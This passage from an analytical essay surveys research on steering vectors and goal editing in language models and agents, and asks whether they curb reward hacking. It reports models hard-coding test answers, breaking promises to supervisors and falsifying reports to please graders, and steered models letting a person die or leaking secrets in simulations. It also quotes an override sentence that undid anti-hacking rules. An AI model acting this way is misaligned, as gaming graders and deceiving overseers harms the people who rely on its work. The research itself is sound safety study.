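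Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, went further and let outcomes determine the edit itself. Their method, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, comes closer to goal selection than most steering does, because it changes something that the agent's designers built to hold a goal. The main experiments used agents that play Minecraft. These agents turn an instruction into a goal embedding, a list of numbers $g$ that influences every action. The method has four steps:

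1. The agent makes roughly 100 attempts at a task with its current goal embedding.
2. People, or the game's own reward, identify the better and worse attempts.
3. Training adjusts $g$ to favour the better attempts, while every weight in the agent stays frozen.
4. The agent makes new attempts with the new $g$, and the cycle repeats.

For a preferred attempt $w$ and a rejected attempt $l$, step 3 minimises

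$$\mathcal{L}(g) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, g_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the goal embedding before the update. $\Delta_w$ measures how much more likely the new goal makes the preferred attempt, and $\Delta_l$ does the same for the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts.

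As with GRPO, the formula does not depend on why an attempt ranked highly. If an attempt earned its reward through a bug in the game, the update would move the agent's goal towards exploiting the bug.

The method is good at improving performance. Across 17 tasks, it raised two agents' scores by an average of 72.0% and 81.6%. Those averages somewhat overstate the typical gain, because a rise from 1.2% to 7.4% on one task counts as a 517% improvement. The first agent's median improvement was 34%. In altered environments, the method beat fine-tuning all the agent's weights by 13.4%, which suggests that a restricted edit is less likely to overfit to the training environment. However, the method can't create a missing skill, because an agent that never succeeds produces no good attempts to prefer.

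### Training a steering vector with rewards

Reinforcement learning can also train steering vectors directly. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze every weight in four language models and added one trainable vector at the end of each layer. They trained the vectors on mathematics problems, rewarding each correct final answer. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same score that training all its weights produced. Across all the comparisons, results ranged from 7 points below full training to 8 points above it.

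Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, found much the same in an image generator. They trained a set of steering vectors and used the same set for every prompt. The vectors achieved 104.6% of the gain from training weights when the reward was for rendering text correctly, and 103.6% when it came from a model of human preferences, so moving the training from the weights to the activations did not weaken the reward's influence.

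Training on a reward can also produce a mechanism that no one would have chosen. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a vector at only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It worked mostly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, gave about 75% of the same gain. The mechanism was harmless because the model did get more answers right, but an editor who had set out to strengthen "careful reasoning" would have been wrong about what the vector did.

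| Work | What changes | What selects the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues | Activations at one layer | A contrast between stories, then the hack rate for the strength |
| Meek and colleagues | Activations at one layer | Labelled sentences, then validation runs |
| Zhao and colleagues | An agent's goal embedding | Ranked attempts |
| Sinii and colleagues | Activations at every layer | Rewards for correct answers |
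| DeepSeek-R1 | The model's weights | Mainly rewards for correct answers |

Developers can edit a model's internal objectives directly and still use outcomes to decide which edit to make. An edit avoids the failures of outcome-based feedback only to the extent that they selected it on some other basis.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, similarly concludes that training, rewriting a prompt and picking the best of several outputs can all exploit the same mistake in a scorer. In one production system, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

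### How picking the best score inflates it

The sceptical argument can be made exact. Suppose developers test $n$ candidate edits, which might differ in strength, layer or direction. Each has a true quality $Q$ and a test score $M = Q + E$, where $E$ is measurement error. Let $Q$ and $E$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances add, so $M$ has variance 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$.

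The developers keep the edit with the highest $M$. On average its score is

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{\text{best}}] = \sqrt{2}\,c_n$$

where $c_n$ is the expected value of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.16 for 5 draws and 2.51 for 100. The expected quality of an edit that scores $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}\,m = \frac{m}{2}$$

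Quality and error vary equally, so on average half of a high score is quality and half is luck.

| Edits tested | Measured score of the best | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

In this model, a longer search still finds better edits, but the gap between the score and the true quality also grows, from 0.82 with 5 candidates to 1.77 with 100. A noisier test makes the gap much larger. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of the score reflects quality, so the top-scoring edit among 100 scores about 7.9 but has a true quality of about 0.8.

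The same arithmetic applies to the results of Meek and colleagues, who report 20 steering settings, each with 60 attempts at ordinary programming problems. The unsteered model solved 75% of them. The highest rate with steering was 82%, which the researchers describe as a slight increase in capability. With 60 attempts, the standard error is about 5.6 percentage points. If steering had no effect and the errors were independent, we would expect the best of 20 settings to score about 85% by luck. All the settings used the same 30 problems, so the real spread from luck was probably smaller. Even so, the gain in capability could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop in the hack rate, which started at 27%. Luck alone would bring the lowest of 20 settings down to only about 16%, but several settings reached zero.

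Developers can remove this kind of luck by testing the chosen edit again on new problems. Wahi points out that this can expose an edit that fits only the old problems, but a biased judge will make the same mistake on both sets.

### When a few errors are enormous

The calculation assumed that the error is "light-tailed", meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, candidates selected for ever higher scores also have ever higher expected quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, enormous errors are common enough to dominate the top scores. The paper shows that a model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than it was before training, even with the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model.

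To see how this happens, suppose we change the earlier example so that 1 edit in 50 has a fault that adds 10 points to its score without affecting its quality. With 5 candidates, there is a 10% chance that any of them has the fault, and the winner's expected quality is 0.74. With 100 candidates, the chance is 87%, and a faulty edit almost always wins. The winner's expected quality falls to 0.56, even though the developers have done twenty times as much testing.

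Steering can produce errors of this kind. Gemma's degenerate answer still counted as corrigible, and Qwen reached its perfect hack rate when it could no longer recognise a failed test. Searching for the largest effect leads to high steering strengths, where both errors occurred.

### Three replies

Supporters of internal edits can reply that editors usually compare very few candidates. A choice among 5 edits carries at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of information about what the score favours, and a choice among 100 carries at most 6.6 bits. Reinforcement learning uses far more information. In one experiment from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained models on 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem in each of three passes. This produced 90,000 scored attempts, each providing up to one bit.

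This reply is strong for an edit like the one built from stories, but it gets weaker as developers try more layers, directions and sets of examples. They need to count abandoned versions as well as published ones. The reply doesn't apply to Preference Goal Tuning or to vectors trained with rewards, because these use a score from every ranked or rewarded attempt.

Supporters also argue that a change along one direction has little room to encode a new strategy. Ordinary training can build unknown circuitry that happens to fit the data, whereas adding one vector should mostly activate something the model already has. But a small change can have a large effect when it is trained with a reward. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters (26 bytes) of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way and raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate correct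 solutions, reached only 83% with the same number of parameters. Their explanation is that a model learning by imitation has to store many irrelevant details, while a reward picks out what matters.

An edit may produce a hack just by making an existing behavior more likely. For example, a model that has learned from large amounts of code can probably already hard-code an answer. Wahi illustrates this with a calculation over five possible outputs, in which one method could shift probability only along a single fixed scale, and only by a limited amount. When the scorer overrated a bad output that was already common, this method raised the average score from 0.75 to 0.87 while true quality fell from 0.31 to 0.04. When the scorer overrated rare outputs instead, the limit helped, and true quality ended at 0.60, compared with 0.40 for a method that could shift probability freely. A small edit is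 therefore safer against exploits that the model would rarely produce anyway, but not against those it already produces often.

The remaining reply is that a frozen model isn't being trained against its edit, so it can't learn a way around a steering vector. In reinforcement learning, each update changes the model that produces the next outputs, so a small exploit can grow. Meek and colleagues use their directions only while the model runs, partly because models can learn to evade probes used in training.

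This is an advantage while the weights stay frozen, though the developers can still adapt. If they replace every edit that scores badly, they are optimising against the score by hand. Their search is much slower than reinforcement learning, but over enough rounds it can exploit the same flaws in the score.

### Edits as a supplement to feedback

Many researchers who work on steering make a more modest claim than the supporters of goal selection. They expect edits to supplement feedback training and prompting, and to give better but still imperfect control. Meek and colleagues, for example, recommend combining safety measures during training with others during use. On this view, an edit only has to reduce some of the failures of outcome-based feedback that remain after training, without unacceptable drawbacks.

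Critics reply that well-run feedback training is already a strong baseline. Developers can keep collecting ratings on the model's latest outputs and training on them, which tends to produce behaviour that looks very good to the raters in typical cases. Another method could improve on this mainly in cases where training may never find the best behaviour, because it can reinforce only what the model tries, or where raters may give inaccurate labels. An edit could help with both problems if it needed fewer examples, since developers could then label each one more carefully. It could also help if it carried over well from easy cases, which people can judge reliably, to hard ones.

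Preference Goal Tuning offers some support on both counts, because it needs only about 100 attempts and transfers to new environments better than full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning on so little data is a weak version of feedback training, so the comparison doesn't answer the critics. The method also takes its rankings from people or from a reward, so it would learn any mistakes in those rankings.

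Directions found without raters' judgements have a better chance of correcting inaccurate labels. Raters who miss a hack will reward it, but that mistake can't affect a direction built from stories about soufflés and pianos. Such a direction will also have errors, as Qwen's false reports of passing tests showed. It can still be useful alongside feedback if its errors differ from the raters' and developers don't tune it until it satisfies the same raters.

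## Do models contain a goal that can be edited?

Goal selection works only if the model contains something that functions as a goal. Herd doubted that language models do, and Wentworth and Shah disagreed about whether trained systems in general would. Researchers have since looked for such a component in small agents and in language models.

### Shah's doubts about general search

Shah expected useful AI systems to specialise heavily in the domains they trained on, with search playing only a minor role. He also thought that retargeting could fail in a system that did search, and gave A* as an example. A* is a standard route-finding algorithm. At each stage, it explores the position $n$ with the lowest value of

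$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of getting to $n$ from the start, and $h(n)$ is a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. A good heuristic saves the algorithm from exploring most of the map. Shah's objection was that an editor would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal. He expected the heuristics of a powerful AI to be extremely specific to its goal, and saw no clear way to rewrite them.

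Suppose a system starts at square (2, 2) of a grid and has memorised estimates of the distance to its goal at (5, 2). Each step counts as a distance of 1. An editor changes the goal to (0, 2) but not the estimates.

| Next square | $g$ | Old $h$ | $f$ with old $h$ | Correct $h$ | $f$ with correct $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, (3, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| West, (1, 2) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

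With the old estimates, the search goes east first, away from the new goal. This only wastes time on a small grid, but in a problem with an enormous number of options, the search might never reach the goal.

Wentworth replied that a system can generate heuristics automatically by relaxing the problem, or ignoring some of its constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, a useful estimate of the path length between any two points. Such a heuristic depends on the environment rather than on one goal, so it would survive the edit. Wentworth expected trained systems to contain general methods like this, along with knowledge about the environment that helps with many goals.

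Shah then asked which design Wentworth had in mind. If a search only serves one goal, training would likely build in shortcuts for that goal. If a separate process sets up problems and passes them to a search, most of the alignment work lies in that process. Wentworth meant roughly the second design, with the editor replacing only the outermost goal. Shah wondered why training would not already have put "reward" there if a fixed concept could go there without crippling the system. Wentworth's answer explains how the system could keep working after the edit, but not why training would have left that place free.

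Shah also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it was possible because people take on many kinds of jobs and work out how to do them, though he said the result would be far more single-minded than a normal person. He conceded that most people act mainly from habit. Shah came to see Wentworth's design as plausible, but still expected real systems to be more specialised. *The pointer resolution problem* raises a similar doubt about dangerous models, because shortcuts for a particular target would make their search more efficient.

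### Moving the cheese in a maze agent's activations

An early experiment used an agent from the same research as the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese that was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

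Three distances in each maze predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps. The agent therefore seemed to have two goals, and seeing cheese nearby made it more likely to pursue the cheese. This complicates retargeting, which assumes one outermost goal that an editor can replace.

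About halfway through the network, the researchers found 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. Eleven of them were active where the cheese was. To test these eleven, the researchers replaced their activations with ones from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely move at the fork 40% of the time when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and 11% of the time when it had the cheese in the same place. So the channels mainly carried the cheese's location, along with some other information.

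The researchers then edited the map directly. They set one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, and the agent often headed for the matching part of the maze. To measure how reliably this worked, they took the probability of each correct move $a_t$ along the direct route to the target, and calculated the geometric mean over its $n$ steps:

$$P = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)^{1/n}$$

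In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, $P$ averaged 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all eleven. These are averages per step, not success rates. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the whole route only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% at 0.695, though it might still arrive after a detour.

Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. The edits also worked less well in larger mazes and for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. The agent sometimes didn't go to the target, just as it sometimes didn't go to real cheese.

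Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but the edit looks more like a change of belief, because it misinforms the agent about where the cheese is without changing its tendency to seek cheese. Another of their edits supports this reading. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations without cheese from those with it. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and the agent often acted as if it couldn't see the cheese. Adding the vector made no difference.

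The agent's unwanted, misgeneralized goal was to reach the top-right corner. Adding a vector for that corner drew the agent there more strongly, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to go, so the edits did not remove the goal.

### Transplanting weights between agents

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a direct attempt to test Wentworth's idea. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. It earned rewards for increasingly complex achievements, which required gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. The researchers chose this game because they thought it might encourage long-term planning that an editor could redirect.

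The researchers first trained probes to read the agent's current goal from its activations. These probes were accurate, but so were probes trained only on the agent's raw observations. When a hungry agent faces a cow, for example, a probe can predict the agent's next action from the observation alone, without detecting a goal. The results therefore gave no evidence that the activations contained more information about goals than the observations did. Steering along the directions the probes had learned did not make the agent pursue other goals.

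Editing the weights worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the agent on different rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted some of their weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights, or 0.01% to 1%, was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned one on the new task.

This shows that a small part of a network can have a large effect on what an agent does, but it doesn't show that the part is a general-purpose goal. The researchers think the transplants strengthened reflexes, such as mining coal when it is nearby. Each task had its own weights, and the researchers found no common setting that could give the agent an arbitrary new target. This fits Shah's expectations better than Wentworth's. But they also cite an agent that other teams found to plan by searching forwards and backwards. That agent's environment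 offered no alternative goals, so it couldn't be used to test retargeting.

The transplant also doesn't avoid outcome-based feedback, because every weight the researchers copied came from fine-tuning on a reward. As with Preference Goal Tuning, the transplant could carry over any exploit that earned the reward.

### Telling goals, traits and beliefs apart

Language models are harder to interpret because a goal, a trait or a belief can each produce the same behaviour. If steering stops a model from hard-coding answers to tests, the model might now aim to give users working code (a change of goal), be more cautious about everything (a change of trait), or expect a person to read the code (a change of belief).

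The differences should appear when circumstances change. A model that aims at working code should switch methods if another method works better. A cautious model should stay cautious even when caution doesn't help the user. A model that expects a human reader should go back to hard-coding once it learns that nobody will read the code.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this logic to test whether models pursue their grader's approval. This is the Apollo Research and OpenAI test that vigji later tried on Olmo 3. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a behaviour $f$, such as using double quotation marks in code, while another authority $D$ preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two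 preferences. If $R$ is how often each copy then shows the behaviour, the gap is

$$\Delta_f = \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f), \qquad \mathrm{logit}\,p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $G$ is the grader and $\neg f$ is the opposite behaviour. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents need an opposing authority because models otherwise treat all authorities as agreeing. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favoured a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. If the documents included only one authority, a model that serves its users would look much like one that serves its grader.

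The main results come from snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish the work only by breaking that promise. The other authority in the documents was OpenAI's leadership.

| Snapshot | Broke promise when grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
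|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the early snapshot's odds of breaking its promise but multiplied the late snapshot's odds by about 68. The researchers found a similar pattern when they tested whether the model would falsify a regulatory report.

They also measured neutral choices of coding style across 14 evaluations. The gap grew during training whenever the conflict involved the grader, but changed little in conflicts between users, leadership and EU law. The late snapshot had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general. Training a model to hack had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b this way, and the model's average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.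 In a version of Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These results are good evidence of something like a goal. The model's behaviour followed what it believed the grader preferred, on matters as different as quotation marks and broken promises. A dishonest trait wouldn't explain why the late snapshot kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The results also suggest an answer to Shah's question, since reinforcement learning may put something like "whatever the grader rewards" in the place that Wentworth wanted to edit.

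However, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about the grader, not its motivation. They did not locate the goal, so their work doesn't show where to edit. Their measure also doesn't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. If approval is only a means, editing out the model's interest in it would leave the underlying goal in place.

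The experiment has other weaknesses. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and vigji did not find the effect in Olmo 3. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Both sets of documents made the early snapshot break fewer promises than before, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. As a check, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority. The measure identified the right authority on short Python tasks, but on three other evaluations it scored the model trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader.

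Some evidence comes from the internal representations of Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues recount that Anthropic found distinct representations of more and less hackable environments in the model. Steering against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model was using this representation to earn reward. But the steering could have lowered reward either by weakening a goal of satisfying the grader or by stopping the model from detecting that it had a grader.

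### What "automated grading" changes

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. The researchers gave 270 pairs of prompts to Qwen3.6-27B. Both prompts in a pair contained the same task, but one said that a script would verify the answer and the other said that a human would evaluate it. The researchers found a direction by difference-in-means, then steered along it at one layer.

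Steering the model towards automated grading made it more likely to let a person die and to leak company secrets in simulated scenarios. It also made the model less agreeable and more likely to give answers it knew were false. Steering towards human grading made the model more likely to play fairly against a chess engine. It also improved the model's answers when a flawed grading instruction meant that better answers would lower its score.

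Steering the model either way along this direction made some bad behavior more common, though. When steered towards automated grading, the model killed more in text-based games but deceived and manipulated less. When steered towards human grading, it cheated more on ImpossibleBench, usually with a long explanation of why the user's request left it no other way to pass the tests.

The researchers think that steering changes the model's persona broadly, perhaps making it treat tasks as games to exploit ruthlessly, because a narrower explanation doesn't fit all the results. On the narrower explanation, steering changes only the model's belief about who will grade it, and the model then does what that grader would reward. This fits the false answers, because the model reasoned that trivia tests often count common misconceptions as correct. It may also explain the drop in deception, since there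 is little point in manipulating a script. But it doesn't explain why a script would reward letting someone die.

A reader suggested that a different belief could explain the deaths: that nothing in an automatically graded task has real consequences. The reader proposed testing this by keeping the automated grader but telling the model that its actions would affect real people. If the harmful behaviour disappeared, that would be evidence that it came from a belief about context rather than a ruthless trait.

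Another reader noticed that the prompts differed in two ways. The script checked whether an answer was correct, while the human judged its overall quality. The reader wrote prompts for all four combinations of machine or human ($M$ or $H$) and correctness or quality ($C$ or $Q$), and used their average activations to define two directions:

$$v_{\text{grader}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(MC - HC) + (MQ - HQ)\big]$$

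$$v_{\text{criterion}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(MC - MQ) + (HC - HQ)\big]$$

The two directions add up to $MC - HQ$, the contrast the original researchers used. Their vector was a fairly even mixture of the two, with a cosine similarity of 0.66 to the grader direction and 0.76 to the criterion direction. The reader removed the overlap between the two directions and steered with each one separately. Each cell in the table compares steering at a strength of −0.1 (towards human grading or judgements of quality) with steering at +0.1 (towards machine grading or checks for correctness).

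| Vector | Lethal choice | Leaking secrets | Reward hacking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% → 88% | 72% → 88% | 13 → 23 |
| Grader only | 72% → 72% | 72% → 72% | 12 → 23 |
| Criterion only | 56% → 78% | 50% → 92% | 18 → 15 |
| Random | 66% → 72% | 78% → 62% | 18 → 17 |

Reward hacking depended on who the grader was, and harmful choices depended on what the grader was checking, so the apparent single switch between personas was at least two separate effects. The reader also found almost no similarity (0.02) between the original vector and a direction for ruthless versus ethical behaviour. The original vector doesn't seem to encode ruthlessness directly, though it could still trigger ruthless behaviour later in the network.

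The random vector shifted leaking by 16 percentage points at this strength and by 46 points at a strength of 0.3, so the results for harmful choices are unreliable under stronger steering. The reader described the experiments as rushed, but they still show that the original label was too simple.

### One persona for each context

The researchers had argued more broadly in *RL creates split personas* (2026) that reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever persona, with its values and beliefs, is most likely to earn reward in a given context. This extends the account by Marks, Lindsey and Olah in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), in which models learn to simulate many characters from text, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

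If the split-personas view is right, a model has no single goal to edit. Changing the persona that appears in conversation might not change the one that appears in automatically graded programming tasks. The maze agent had a simple version of this problem, because weakening its pursuit of cheese did not weaken its tendency to head for the corner.

In the comments on *RL creates split personas*, one reader objected that the split-persona view doesn't really explain the model that Anthropic trained on hackable tasks, which appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader. Its behaviour looks more like one aim that depends on a grader being present than like a ruthless character. Another critic pointed out that the view is hard to disprove, because its supporters can explain any surprising result by proposing a new split.

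The disagreement may be partly due to differences between the models. In the discussion of *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, one of the researchers guessed that Qwen's behaviour came almost entirely from a collection of misaligned heuristics rather than from reasoning about its grader. But the late o3 snapshot sometimes reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward before it broke its promise. Larger models with more reinforcement learning may therefore have something closer to a goal, but nobody has run both experiments on the same model.

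### An internal estimate of success

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that resembles the value function in Byrnes's plan. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which an assistant had to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash". The assistant received +1 when a paragraph followed the rule and −1 when it did not. To compute the direction, they took the first paragraph after the assistant had discovered the rule, and subtracted the model's average activations before the paragraph satisfied the rule from its average activations afterwards.

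The resulting direction seems to track the model's estimate of whether its current approach will succeed. Steering towards high value made Qwen less likely to question its working on mathematics problems, and its code had fewer explanatory comments. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. The direction is therefore similar to the one for a task going badly that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted.

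Training on preferences can change what the model values in this sense. The researchers trained 50 versions of Qwen to choose a particular word from a list. That word had the highest value of all the options in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% after. The trained models also wrote fewer comments in their code when they had to use the preferred word in variable names, so the learned preference affected unrelated work.

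Reinforcement learning may use an axis that already exists in the model. According to AI Beat (2026), Andy Q Han, David J. Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov trained language models in a maze whose contents had no particular meaning, and found that the training used an existing axis of reward and punishment. This supports the idea that reward selects from what a model has already learned. One of the authors acknowledged in the discussion of the paper, *How's it going*, that they had not tested very broadly how the axis behaves outside the training conditions.

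A direction for value would be a natural place to select a goal if raising the value of something made the model pursue it. Jiang and colleagues tested a simple version of this by raising the value of one option in the user's list, but the model did not choose that option more often. They conclude that the direction reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable it finds a word. Raising this value makes Qwen more committed to its current plan, unlike the change in Byrnes's moon example, so it would be the wrong edit for a model that had started to cheat.

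## Does steering reduce reward hacking?

Steering can sharply reduce reward hacking in a finished model, in some experiments to zero. But a lower hack rate doesn't show why the model hacks less. Similarly, an accountant who is tempted to invent an entry to make the books balance might not do so for several reasons. The accountant might stop wanting books that only look right, which is a change of aim, or might feel less pressure to finish and leave the gap visible. The accountant might also misread the total and conclude that the books balance. The accountant doesn't invent an entry in any of these cases, but in the last one has lost the ability to notice a failure.

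Supporters of goal selection need steering to change the model's goal. A developer who just wants fewer hacks could settle for steering that only reduces the pressure to hack, provided it works better than telling the model not to cheat.

### Steering against hacking itself

Meek and colleagues tested steering on ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by cheating. Qwen3.5-27B worked on each task as an agent, writing code and running the tests for up to 120 turns. The experiment is small because an average attempt took about three hours. They started with 103 transcripts, 42 of which ended in a hack. They used 24 of the hacked transcripts to find directions and eight to choose settings, then tested each setting twice on each of 30 other tasks. They picked ten of these tasks because Qwen had hacked them before, so the unsteered hack rate of 27% partly reflects that choice.

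They compared three kinds of vector. The averaged vector is the difference between sentences in which Qwen was hacking and sentences in which it declined to. The optimised vector was trained on 108 hacking sentences, each paired with six honest alternatives. For the rules vector, they gave Qwen written rules against hacking and contrasted the sentences in which it cited a rule with the rest of its reasoning. They left out the rules' labels, such as "ARH1", so that the vector would not simply represent the label.

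The table shows selected results. The first two percentage columns are from the impossible tasks, and the last is from the original, solvable versions.

| Method | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Averaged vector, capped at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Averaged vector, capped at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Averaged vector, −2 added | 3% | 80% | 72% |
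| Optimised vector, capped at −12 | 0% | 75% | 65% |
| Optimised vector, 16 added | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Rules vector, floored at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
| Rules vector, 8 added | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Written rules in the prompt, no steering | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Every method except flooring could bring the hack rate down to 3% or less. The best solve rate was 82%. That improvement could easily be due to chance, but it suggests that steering did little harm to Qwen's coding ability.

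Preventing a hack did not always produce an honest submission. With the averaged vector capped at −8, hacks fell from 16 to 2 in 60 attempts, while honest submissions rose from 36 to 43 and attempts that ended in neither rose from 8 to 15. Adding the optimised vector produced 55 honest submissions. However, all six of its honest alternatives included an instruction to submit the work honestly, so the researchers had trained the vector to promote one of the outcomes they later measured.

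### Capping compared with addition

Meek and colleagues tried capping because it should be gentler than addition, and because a brief spike along the hacking direction predicted a hack better than a high average did. Cutting off the spikes therefore seemed a natural way to intervene.

Capping disturbed Qwen's activations less than addition did, but its behavioural results weren't clearly better. With the averaged vector, capping at −8 and adding −2 gave the same hack rate, and their solve rates differed by only three attempts. With the optimised vector, Qwen solved 63% to 70% of the original tasks under capping and 72% to 82% under addition.

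Intervening only when activations are high also depends on high activations being a good warning of a hack. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) found in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* that these activations can be a poor warning. They fine-tuned Qwen agents on benign examples, hacking examples or mixtures of the two, then ran them in a text-based household game with extra actions that allowed cheating, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that a task was complete.

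The agent trained only on hacking examples had the highest average hacking score, 0.97 out of 1, but exploited the game in just 1.9% of its steps. An agent trained on a mixture of hacking and other examples had a lower score, 0.89, but exploited the game in 45% of its steps. Subtracting a hacking direction reduced cheating in selected agents trained on mixtures. Subtracting it all the time reduced cheating most, while subtracting it only when a score passed a threshold had less consistent effects. Wilhelm and Kao treat the result as evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but not as a complete remedy.

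### Steering compared with written rules

The written rules alone cut Qwen's hacking to one attempt in 60, so adding a vector could prevent at most one more hack. The rules prohibited specific tricks and required Qwen to report impossible tests and recheck its plan against them after every failed test, which made them much more detailed than a request not to cheat. Using these rules takes extra tokens but, unlike steering, doesn't require access to the model's activations.

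Meek and colleagues argue that steering should be more robust than prompting, because a user can override a prompt. To demonstrate this, they added a sentence to the task, supposedly from the task's owner, saying that the only goal was to pass the tests and that any rule to the contrary did not apply. This sentence undid most of the improvement from the written rules, even though those rules told Qwen to ignore any instruction that encouraged gaming the tests.

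But the researchers did not test the steered model with the same sentence, so it is still unknown whether steering shares the prompt's weakness. Steering could hold up better, since the user can't switch it off. The sentence could also make Qwen so much more inclined to hack that a vector of the same strength would no longer be enough.

### What the hacking vector changed

There is little evidence that the vectors gave Qwen a different aim. The averaged vector seems to represent trickery in general, because it also affected fiction. Meek and colleagues asked Qwen for short stories in which the main character would lose out by answering a question honestly. In one, the owner of a stereo that broke just after its warranty ended is asked whether it was damaged in the post. Across six such scenarios, the character lied in 33% of stories without steering and in 56% with strong steering towards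 hacking.

Steering away from hacking with equal strength reduced lying only to 27%. In one scenario about a job applicant with an exaggerated résumé, it increased lying from 14 to 18 of 20 stories. The results fit a broad trait better than a specific goal of passing tests, though a character's lies don't show that Qwen itself would lie.

The vector may also make Qwen more confident that its work is fine. When the researchers translated the non-hacking end of the direction into words, the words included "confirm", "correct" and "continue". Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues got similar words, including "no error", "no problem" and "confirm", from the opposite end of their direction for a task going badly. When they steered their Qwen model strongly towards that end, it could no longer recognise a failed test.

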